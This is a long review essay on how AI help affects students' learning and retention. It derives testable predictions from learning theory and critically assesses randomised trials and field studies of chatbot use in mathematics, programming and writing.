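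### When should a tutor help?

A teacher planning a lesson decides once whether students should struggle before getting help, but a tutoring program makes this choice at every step a student takes. Koedinger and Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. McLaren, in *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning*, quotes their question of how a learning environment should balance giving and withholding help so that students learn as much as possible. Help gets a stuck student moving again, but it may also do the thinking the student needed to do. A student who gets no help may work out the answer or waste the lesson.

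Koedinger and Aleven wrote about Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student's work step by step, respond to errors and offer hints on request. The last hint in a series usually gives the answer. By 2005, hundreds of schools were using versions that made students wait before seeing it. Designers widely believed that the wait would discourage students from asking for hints they didn't need and improve learning, but researchers working on another tutoring program then knew of no study that had tested this.

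Researchers who experimented with such software concluded that a moderate level of help produced better learning than more or less help. In three experiments, some students solved every problem with a tutoring program's hints and feedback, while others alternated such problems with worked examples. Those who also studied examples learned no more, but they learned more efficiently. Earlier studies had found larger benefits from worked examples, but compared them with solving problems without help. A program that corrects errors and gives hints already prevents much of the fruitless searching that examples are meant to avoid.

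A middle level of help is hard to turn into a rule for a program. The expertise reversal effect implies that students should get less help as they improve. But when researchers later compared several levels of help in tutoring software, they found differences in time and mental effort and no sign that students with more or less prior knowledge needed different materials. Koedinger and Aleven called the balance between giving and withholding help a fundamental open problem and asked for theories precise enough to specify when a program should do each.

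## What do these findings predict about AI help?

Research on desirable difficulties, productive failure and cognitive load implies five predictions about AI help that a trial could prove wrong, although this research can't yet give a program the precise rules that Koedinger and Aleven wanted. Researchers have to decide in advance which results would count against each prediction. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, derive similar propositions about AI at work.

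### The work the AI takes over

AI help should reduce learning when the AI performs the mental operation that the later test requires. Solving a word problem about a thrown ball involves turning the description into an equation, choosing a method, doing the algebra and checking that the answer makes sense. If the exam asks students to set up equations, a chatbot that sets them up during practice should harm learning, while one that only does the arithmetic should do little harm.

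The prediction depends on how closely practice matches the test. In a 1977 experiment by Morris and colleagues, which Matuschak describes in *Transfer-appropriate processing*, people who had practised judging rhymes did better on a rhyming test than people who had thought about what the words meant. Bjork sees this as compatible with his own account, suggesting that desirable difficulties tend to make learners practise the kinds of thinking they will need later. He also believes that many difficulties, perhaps most, are not desirable, which implies that AI could remove much of the effort in a task without harming learning. Brcic and Frljic (2026), in *The Effortless Trap*, likewise want AI to take over busywork such as formatting and looking things up, and to leave students to practise the skill they are trying to build.

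A trial could test this with two chatbots, one that sets up the equation and leaves the algebra to the student, and one that does the reverse. All the students would then take an unaided test of both skills. Each group should do worse than the other on the part its chatbot did. If the groups did equally well on both parts, or one group did worse on both, that would count against the prediction. *The generative paradox* (2026) also treats the effect of AI as depending on which operations people still get to practise. Researchers would have to list those operations before the trial.

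### An invented example of delay

The harm AI help does to retention should also grow with the delay before the test. People can easily recall a solution for a while after reading it, so a test on the same afternoon should make the help look better than it is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two people practise the same skill for an hour, and their learning is scored from 0 to 1. One works alone and solves 10 problems. The other uses a chatbot, solves 4 problems and reads the solutions to 16 more. Each problem solved adds 0.04, of which the learner retains 70%. Each solution read adds 0.015, of which the learner retains 50%. The last column shows the results if each solution read adds 0.03 instead.

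| | Alone | With AI | With AI, learning more from each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From solving | 10 × 0.04 = 0.40 | 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 | 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 |
| From reading | 0 | 16 × 0.015 = 0.24 | 16 × 0.03 = 0.48 |
| Straight afterwards | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Later | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.70 × 0.16 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.232 | 0.70 × 0.16 + 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.352 |

On an immediate test, a learner who uses AI in the ordinary way would score the same as one who works alone, but on a later test the AI learner would score lower. If the solutions were more useful, the AI learner would score higher on both tests despite forgetting what they read faster than what they solved, so faster forgetting alone is not enough to make AI help harmful. The two learners would score the same on the later test if each solution added 0.021, about half as much as solving a problem adds.

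The theories don't give these numbers. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* argues that the dispute over how much to help learners won't be settled in favor of one side. Researchers will have to measure how well different amounts of help work for a given goal and level of knowledge.

The example also shows that a growing disadvantage is easy to measure wrongly. Suppose the AI learner barely reads the solutions before copying them, so each adds only 0.005. This learner is then 0.16 behind the one who worked alone straight afterwards (0.24 against 0.40) and 0.128 behind later (0.152 against 0.28). The gap shrinks because both forget some of what they knew, even though the AI learner forgets a larger share. A fairer measure is the share of early knowledge that each group keeps. If people who used AI keep at least as large a share as people who worked alone, the prediction fails.

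*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns that AI might disrupt both encoding (getting something into memory) and retention. For a learner who copies, the problem is mainly encoding, and it would already show on an early test.

### Trying before getting help

Learners who try a problem before getting AI help should do better than learners who get the help first, provided good teaching follows the attempt. The advantage should appear on tests of concepts and transfer, where productive failure has its best results, and not on tests of routine procedures. If learners who got the help first did at least as well on a delayed test of concepts and transfer, that would count against the prediction.

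Researchers have to define "good teaching" before the trial, or they could blame any disappointing result on poor teaching. An AI would have to build on students' own solutions, as the teacher did in Kapur's lessons. For instance, it could show a student why their measure of consistency changes when the seasons come in a different order. A chatbot that gives everyone the same standard solution would not be a fair test of productive failure. Both groups should also get equally good explanations and the same total time.

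Brcic and Frljic build this order into a lesson plan. Students first try a hard problem without AI, then use AI for hints, examples and practice, and then take an unaided test. Their plan covers only a learner's first encounter with an idea, and they leave long-term retention to later review.

Riva and colleagues group attempt-first help with hints, explanations and gradually fading support, and predict that all of these will lead to more learning on delayed tests than AI that supplies solutions. A trial should test each kind of help separately, because hints during the first attempt have added little in productive failure experiments. Riva and colleagues also predict that this kind of help will be no worse than having no AI, within a margin set in advance. If the margin were 0.1 SD, a trial would have to rule out a loss larger than that. This is a stricter standard than finding no significant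 difference, which a small trial could do even if the help caused real harm.

### Beginners and complex material

Beginners facing complex material should gain from full AI explanations, but more advanced learners should not. In *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018) estimate that a beginner solving 2x + 5 = 3 may have to keep a dozen or more connected elements in mind at once, while an expert may have to keep only one.

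In a 2015 experiment, beginners learned geometry formulae better by producing them but learned to use the formulae better by studying worked examples. More advanced learners did better at both when they produced the answers. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports similar results from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 SD better with more support, and those with a lot did 0.428 SD better with less. The studies covered many kinds of teaching support, so the figures may not apply to a chatbot's explanations.

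The prediction would lose support if full explanations helped advanced learners as much as beginners, or if they failed to help beginners with complex material. Prior knowledge varies by degree, so no exact line separates the two groups, and researchers should choose a pretest and a cut-off before they see the final scores. The pretest has to cover the topic of the lesson, because a student can be advanced in algebra and a beginner in statistics.

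### How much people think they have learned

These findings predict that people who learn with AI help will overestimate how much they have learned, and by more than people who work alone. Learners tend to judge their learning by how easily practice goes, and AI makes practice easier. Brcic and Frljic cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in demanding, active classes learned more but felt they were learning less.

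Researchers could ask both groups at the end of practice to estimate their scores on an unaided test a week later. They need the group without AI for comparison because people often fail to allow for forgetting, whatever they study with. If the AI group overestimated its scores by no more than the other group, the prediction would be wrong.

Asking people how well they did while using AI would not test this. *The generative paradox* mentions two studies of logical reasoning in which people working with AI overestimated their own performance. But they were judging work they had just done with help, and they might have guessed more realistically how well they would do alone a week later.

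### Other explanations for a lower score

In *Unwanted Ease*, Kaminske observes that a graph from a recent AI experiment looks much like one from an experiment on interleaving. In both, the group that did better during practice did worse on the test. But people who practised with AI could score lower on an unaided test for several reasons besides easier practice.

One possible explanation for the gap is that people who used AI spent less time studying. In the invented example, both people used the full hour. If the AI learner had stopped after ten problems, with four solved and six read, they would later have held 0.157. Even if each solution they read added 0.03, they would later hold only 0.202, less than the 0.28 of the person working alone. Solutions that useful put the AI learner ahead only if they spend the time they save reading more solutions. Researchers can test this explanation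 by giving both groups the same study time. If the gap disappears, less study time was probably the cause.

Time is harder to separate from mental work in field data. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found that students spent less time on problems that chatbots could solve and did worse on such problems in supervised tests. But the study times and test scores came from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether those who saved time were the ones who did worse. Time and mental work are also partly linked, because recalling a method usually takes longer than reading it.

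People may also give up on problems they could have solved. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured persistence by giving people a button to skip problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a decision not to try. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do.

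Skipping is an imperfect measure of persistence, since someone who has no idea how to start may also skip. In each of the three experiments, extra skipping could explain at most about half of the AI group's lower score. Some people may have given up without skipping, though, by typing a careless guess. Paying people for correct answers on the unaided test would help to distinguish reduced effort from missing knowledge, because payment can restore only effort.

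Over a whole term, students who leave their homework to a chatbot may become less engaged with the course, perhaps missing lectures or no longer asking questions, and learn less for that reason. If so, they should also do worse on topics they practised without AI. Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which students could paste into a chatbot, with problems that students had to answer by manipulating a graph on the screen. A general loss of engagement should affect both kinds, whereas AI doing the practice should mainly affect the word problems. This comparison will become less useful as more AI systems can read graphs and operate a browser.

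Finally, the shock of losing a tool may lower people's scores for a while. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues gave the comparison group in one experiment a sidebar with solutions to three earlier problems, and removed it before the test. Both groups therefore saw a similar change on the screen, but losing three solutions they had already seen was surely less disruptive than losing a chatbot that could answer everything. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and Riva and colleagues point out that a drop then may reflect motivation or changed conditions. A test a week later would help, because the shock should have worn off by then but any gaps in knowledge would remain.

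### Where the theories disagree or make no prediction

Suppose a beginner reads a full AI solution to a complex problem instead of trying to solve it. Research on generation suggests that they will learn less, but cognitive load theory predicts that they will learn more. If they do learn more, a supporter of desirable difficulties can still reply that trying to solve the problem was an undesirable difficulty.

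Chen and colleagues object that the desirable difficulties framework has no measure of how difficult the material is, and they propose counting its connected elements. This is an improvement, but the count depends on what the learner already knows, so researchers could still adjust it after the trial. Bjork and Bjork accept that researchers need to identify desirable difficulties in advance. They endorse Hodges and Lohse's conditions that a difficulty should be relevant to the task, add something the learner isn't already doing, and be one the learner can overcome.

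The theories also differ on the effect of delay. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by van Gog and Kester in which some people only studied worked examples of how to find faults in electrical circuits, while others studied examples and then solved problems. The groups did equally well at first, but those who had only studied examples did better on a delayed test. This is the opposite of the usual result for retrieval practice. The prediction that the harm from AI help grows with delay is therefore safest for material that learners could mostly manage alone.

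Productive failure and cognitive load theory make opposite predictions about whether beginners learn more by attempting problems before or after an explanation. If older students who are new to a complex mathematical concept retain more when the explanation comes first, that result supports cognitive load theory and counts against productive failure.

The theories do not predict how large a loss or gain will be, or what students will do with the time they save. Bjork and Bjork admit to having been "quite guilty of ignoring" motivation. The theories also do not predict whether a student with a chatbot will study a solution or just copy it, even though that can decide whether the student benefits.

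## Do people know less after AI has supplied the answers?

Several randomised trials have compared people who could get answers from an AI while they practised with people who could not. In most of them, the AI users did better during practice but worse on an unaided test afterwards. In a few there was no clear difference, and in some trials of purpose-built AI tutors, people learned more with the AI. Liu and colleagues, who reported their own experiments in 2026, described most earlier evidence as correlational or from small samples. Most researchers have tested people within minutes of practice, which measures learning but not retention.

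### A trial in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, whose classes were randomly assigned to one of three ways of practising mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on the topic without help. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and would give answers. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints and included input from teachers.

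During practice sessions, pupils with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work. It also reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

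The exam results roughly fit the first prediction, that AI help does harm when the AI does the mental work the test requires. GPT Base could solve whole problems, as the exam required pupils to do, while GPT Tutor left more of the work to them. But teachers' input probably also made GPT Tutor's help more reliable, so the trial can't show how much of the harm came from giving answers. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam than those who had a textbook.

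The 17% is a share of the comparison group's average grade, not a difference in SD. It is less precise than a sample of 1,000 pupils would suggest, because the researchers randomised about 50 classes rather than individual pupils. Pupils took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial shows that those with GPT Base had learned less by the end of the lesson, but not whether they would also have forgotten more by the following week.

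### Tests after 45 days and after two

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025), 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to research a topic in AI and prepare a ten-minute presentation for a small group of classmates. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 however they liked. The others had to rely on course notes, library databases, books and ordinary web searches. Barcaui did not grade the presentations, so we can't compare how well the two groups did while preparing and presenting. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

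The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted the scores for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65, or from about 0.7 SD to 0.4. Barcaui concluded that using ChatGPT lowered scores by more than the shorter study time explained. But students decided how long to study after they knew which group they were in. Someone who studied for four and a half hours was unusually diligent for the ChatGPT group but unusually quick or careless for the other, so adjusting for study time means the comparison is no longer between similar students.

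The test also had problems. Only 85 of the 120 students took it, although the two groups lost almost equal numbers. Each student had presented one topic, but the test covered all the topics, so many questions may have been about material the student had never prepared.

The biggest problem for a claim about retention is the lack of an early test. Barcaui draws a forgetting curve for each group and describes the ChatGPT group's as steeper. But both curves start from an assumed score of 100% on the day of learning, so the group with the lower final score was bound to have the steeper curve. The students who used ChatGPT may have known less from the start.

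A trial from September 2026 did include an early test. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year computing students in Sydney 30 minutes for three short exercises in the programming language C. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. Straight afterwards, and again 48 hours later, the students answered ten questions about the exercises without seeing their code. The results cover 55 students:

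| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises, with help | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The gap in recall was 0.71 SD at the end of the session and 0.77 SD two days later, and Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in how fast the groups forgot. When asked for a line from their own program immediately after the session, 85% of the web-search group could give one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group.

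Here too the AI users spent less time, 16.4 minutes on average against 24.1. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this because the tool itself affected how long people worked, and they acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of shorter study from those of shallower study. Their average also combines 15 ChatGPT users who pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution with 14 who wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it.

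The quiz included general programming questions and questions about details of the students' own solutions. Remembering those details is some evidence of how closely a student engaged with the work, but it isn't the same as skill, because a good programmer can forget last week's code and still write a similar program.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a Python program do several things at once. None had used it before, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

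The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026), a difference of 0.74 SD. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. But the AI group was only about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. Less time studying is therefore a much weaker explanation for the lower scores here than in the trials by Barcaui and by Bergh and Vassar.

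The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, whereas both groups had read plenty of code. This pattern fits the first prediction more closely than a lower total score does, because the AI group fell furthest behind on the kind of work the AI had taken over. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison, though, and with 26 people in each group the pattern could be due to chance.

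They also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
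| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who is lost will keep asking for fixes, so in the last group a poor grasp of Trio may have caused the heavy use of AI rather than resulted from it.

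Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies give two reasons for caution about small trials. In one with 20 people, the quiz difference was 1.7 SD, more than twice what the main study found. In another, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record screens. Barcaui had no such check on the students who were supposed to study without AI, and if some of them used it, the true difference may be larger than reported.

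### Trials that found no clear loss

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a university course on mathematical proof. The researchers gave 75 randomly chosen students early access to a GPT-4o chatbot and to a separate tool, running GPT-4o or o1-preview, that commented on proofs the students had already written. Another 78 students got access only after the next exam. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points on a scale of roughly 100. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher.

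This result is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss large enough to matter. If scores on that exam varied about as much as on the previous one, where the SD was around 12 points, the estimate is a loss of 0.2 SD. The students who were waiting could also use any other chatbot for their homework, which would have made the groups more alike.

Later in the course, when everyone had access to the chatbot, students who sent it more messages did worse on the next exam, by about three points for every 100 messages. Chen and colleagues suspect that these students let the chatbot do their reasoning. But less confident students sent more messages, and struggling students have more to ask about, so trouble with the material could explain both the messages and the lower scores. The researchers adjusted for earlier grades and confidence, which only partly rules this out.

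Two other experiments had similar results. Chen and colleagues describe a 90-minute programming exercise by Bassner and colleagues, in which some students had ChatGPT, some had an AI tutor that gave hints and some had no AI. Both AI groups got better marks on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither gained significantly more knowledge. Bergh and Vassar mention an early study of beginners learning Python, in which AI improved their coding but had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later. In all three experiments, AI improved performance without a matching gain in learning. It didn't clearly reduce learning either, but a teacher who relied on the marks would have overestimated how much students had learned.

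### Three problems after the AI has gone

Liu and colleagues tested 1,222 adults in three online experiments with GPT-5. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without the AI, and then on three more without it. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, whichever group they were in. The whole session lasted about 13 minutes. The second experiment repeated this with a pretest, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. In all three, people solved more problems while they had the AI and fewer once it was gone:

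| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Difference in SD | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, a standard that anyone could meet with the AI's help. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on the unaided pretest instead. The two groups then lost similar shares of their members, and the effect was less than half as large.

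A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the scores measure willingness to keep going as well as ability. The difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment. The tests also came minutes after the practice and covered fractions, which most of these adults could already handle to some extent. We can therefore learn something from them about how people work just after losing an AI, but very little about whether they would remember something new a week later.

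In the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly got answers solved 65% of the final problems, the 27% who got hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. The group that never had the AI solved 77%. Liu and colleagues had not assigned anyone to a type of use, so the people in each category may have differed from the start. Not using an available AI would not improve their scores, so the 12% were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though pretest scores did not differ significantly between the groups. By the same reasoning, some of those who asked for answers may have been less determined.

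### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

None of these trials shows what happens when pupils use AI for homework over several years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. By June 2025 about 80% of the pupils were using AI. They chose their own tools, most often Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

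The researchers compared how pupils' scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed over the same months among pupils who never started. This method is called difference-in-differences. On a scale where the average score without AI is 100, the main result is roughly

effect = (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20.

The first bracket is the change among pupils who used AI, and the second is the change among pupils who never did. Subtracting the second removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a harder exam.

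Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average time they spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Among pupils who had started at least two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

The method assumes that, without AI, both groups' scores would have changed in the same way. Before they started using AI, future users scored almost exactly the same as the others, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. But a pupil who loses interest in school may turn to AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who were not using AI ever had their scores drop by more than 20% over six months. That is a good answer for 2022 and 2023, when few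 pupils used AI, but a weaker one for 2025, when a pupil who had lost interest in homework would very likely have used a chatbot to do it.

The starting dates are also doubtful. Pupils reported them in a survey in June 2025, and although teachers told them to check when they had registered, nobody knows how many did. One group that the researchers analyse separately reported starting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Other language models existed by then, but it is unlikely that many schoolchildren in this county used them for homework. Strömberg and colleagues argue that errors in the dates would change the apparent timing of the loss but not its final size.

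The size of this effect is a reason for caution. Average monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD. Averaging over seven to nine subjects inflates this figure by making scores less spread out, but the loss in mathematics alone is 0.84 SD, about eight times the gain from the median education programme. The time saved on homework was only 5–6% of a pupil's weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues accept that other things probably contributed. For example, they note that pupils who leave their homework to AI may also get less out of lessons.

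The differences between subjects suggest the same. Pupils most often reported using AI for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30–40% used it for each other subject. Yet the largest losses, 27% on average, came in social sciences such as politics and geography, compared with 17% in English. If only the pupils who used AI for politics had lost marks in it, they would have had to lose more than half their marks. Many pupils probably also did worse in subjects where they weren't using AI. Missing practice in a subject can't explain that, but a general loss of interest in schoolwork could, and so could errors in the survey.

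The losses were concentrated among AI users who finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than any pupil without AI. After more than five months of use, this group made up 81% of AI users. Those who took 50 to 65 minutes got higher homework scores than pupils without AI who worked for as long, and about the same exam scores. They had not been better students beforehand, but pupils chose how long to spend, and those who kept working may have had stricter parents or cared more about learning. Making the others spend an hour on their homework would not necessarily have the same result.

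### Word problems and graphs

Rismanchian and colleagues had no record of who used AI, so they compared word problems from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme, with its graph problems, which students could not simply paste into a chatbot. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

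In 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters after the release. It fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. On a placement test that uses similar problems, college students also became faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

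The evidence on learning comes from the supervised version of that test, where the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60% of students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds means that about 53% now do. The estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to a fall of 44%.

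Comparing two kinds of problem rules out causes that affect both equally, such as weaker students or a change in the software, but not causes that affect only word problems. If students had become worse readers, for instance, they would do worse on word problems whether or not they used AI. Rismanchian and colleagues respond that the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% on the unsupervised version of the test, and that only AI could explain a rise there and a fall on the supervised version. But the rise and the fall could have separate causes. Students may get answers from a chatbot during the unsupervised test, while something else lowers scores on the supervised one.

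Worse reading would not make students faster at word problems, so AI probably did change how they study. It is less certain that this change lowered their test scores, particularly because the study times and the test scores come from different students. No one knows how long before the test these students had learned the material, either. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS.

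### Did people forget faster or learn less?

The evidence so far fits the first prediction reasonably well. In Turkey, AI that gave answers lowered exam scores, while AI that gave hints did not. The programmers' losses were largest on the kind of work they had handed over to AI. But no trial has yet made the decisive comparison, between two chatbots that each do a different part of the same problem. Less study time could also explain much of the loss in the trials by Barcaui and by Bergh and Vassar.

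Researchers have hardly tested the second prediction, that the harm to retention grows with the delay before the test. The trials that report differences in SD look like this when arranged by delay:

| Trial | Time between practice and test | AI group's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes | 0.20 to 0.45 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Minutes | 0.74 SD |
| Bergh and Vassar, first test | Minutes | 0.71 SD |
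| Bergh and Vassar, second test | 48 hours | 0.77 SD |
| Barcaui | 45 days | 0.68 SD |

The gap shows no sign of growing, but these trials differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak. Only Bergh and Vassar tested the same people twice, so only their results can be used to calculate how much early knowledge each group kept. The ChatGPT group kept about 95% (39 out of 41) and the web-search group about 98% (52 out of 53). The difference is in the predicted direction but far too small to count as support.

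The trial also had little chance of finding a larger effect because neither group forgot much in two days. Both groups answered the same ten questions on both tests, so the first test gave everyone retrieval practice and probably slowed their forgetting. A longer delay, with different people taking the early and late tests, might change the result.

The full loss on China's entrance exams appeared only after two years of AI use. These exams cover several years of work, so the loss would grow with longer use even if nobody forgot anything faster. A pupil who started using AI in January had missed practice on one term's material by June, while a pupil who had started two years earlier had missed it on most of the syllabus. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, losses were three or four percentage points larger on the entrance exams than on ordinary exams that June. That could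 reflect faster forgetting of older material, or just that the entrance exams are harder.

A loss that appears in full on the first test fits missing practice at least as well as it fits faster forgetting. It also differs from Roediger and Karpicke's results, in which students who reread did better at first and fell behind only later. None of the trials here found AI users ahead on an early unaided test. Feedback may explain this in Liu and colleagues' trial, because it can remove the early lead and the comparison group saw the correct solution after each mistake. But the programmers who learned Trio without AI had no one to correct them, and they were still ahead of the AI users within minutes. Rereading makes material easier to recall for a while, but many of these AI users seem to have read the answers too briefly to gain even that.

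## When has AI help reduced effort and increased learning?

Some people have learned more with AI than without it, and in a few cases they also did less work. The clearest evidence comes from three experiments on job-application letters in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025).

### Practising cover letters

In the first experiment, 2,238 adults spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter. They then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find. Lira and colleagues randomly assigned them to practise on a new letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles, to practise on it without AI, or to skip practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve another letter without AI, and 87% came back a day later for a similar test.

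A second experiment, with 2,003 people, replaced the group that skipped practice with one that only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten. The differences between groups, in SD, were:

| | Straight afterwards | A day later |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with AI, compared with practice alone | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Practice with AI, compared with no practice | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Practice alone, compared with no practice | 0.09 | 0.05 |
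| Second experiment: practice with AI, compared with practice alone | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Second experiment: seeing an AI example, compared with practice alone | 0.37 | 0.32 |

People who only looked at an example learned as much as those who practised with the AI. They typed nothing and spent about three minutes less on this stage than people who practised alone. The gains had not shrunk after a day, though that is a short delay.

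GPT-4o, an AI model, scored the letters on the five principles. Its scores agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but the AI group's lead in the first experiment was 0.28 SD instead of 0.38 when Claude, a model from another company, did the scoring. The AI tool followed the same five principles, so the people who used it saw exactly what would earn a high score. Their lead was largest for ease of navigation (0.41) and formatting (0.36), which anyone can see on the page, and smallest for making it easy to reply (0.13). Readers who chose which of two applicants to interview, based on their letters, favoured the AI group only slightly, picking them 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone.

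In a third experiment, 2,997 people rewrote a letter alone. The next day they revised it using either the AI tool, a professional editor's comments and rewrite, or examples and tips from a Google search. On the final unaided letter, the AI group scored 0.46 SD higher than the Google group and 0.20 SD higher than the editor group. But readers choosing whom to interview liked the AI and editor groups' letters equally, so the safer conclusion is that the tool taught people about as much as an editor who spent a few minutes on their letter.

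### Learning a new topic in 35 minutes

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. Both groups spent about 32.5 minutes on average, so a difference in study time can't explain the results.

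On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who had been given access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.44 SD, so a lasting gain is likely but not certain. The students who had been given access also wrote better unaided essays a week later, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty.

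Cheating may have inflated the gain on the first test. About 10% of the students with AI access later admitted using forbidden resources on it, compared with 1% of the others, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported cheating on the second test, so the smaller gain on that delayed test is more trustworthy.

The AI group may have forgotten faster, as the second prediction says it would. Its score a week later was about 85% of its first score, compared with 89% for the other group. But the two tests had different numbers of questions, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the AI group did forget more, it still knew at least as much at the end.

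A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted them by how they had used it. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in SD:

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, straight afterwards | Test, a week later | Essay, with AI | Essay, a week later without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mostly asking for explanations | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
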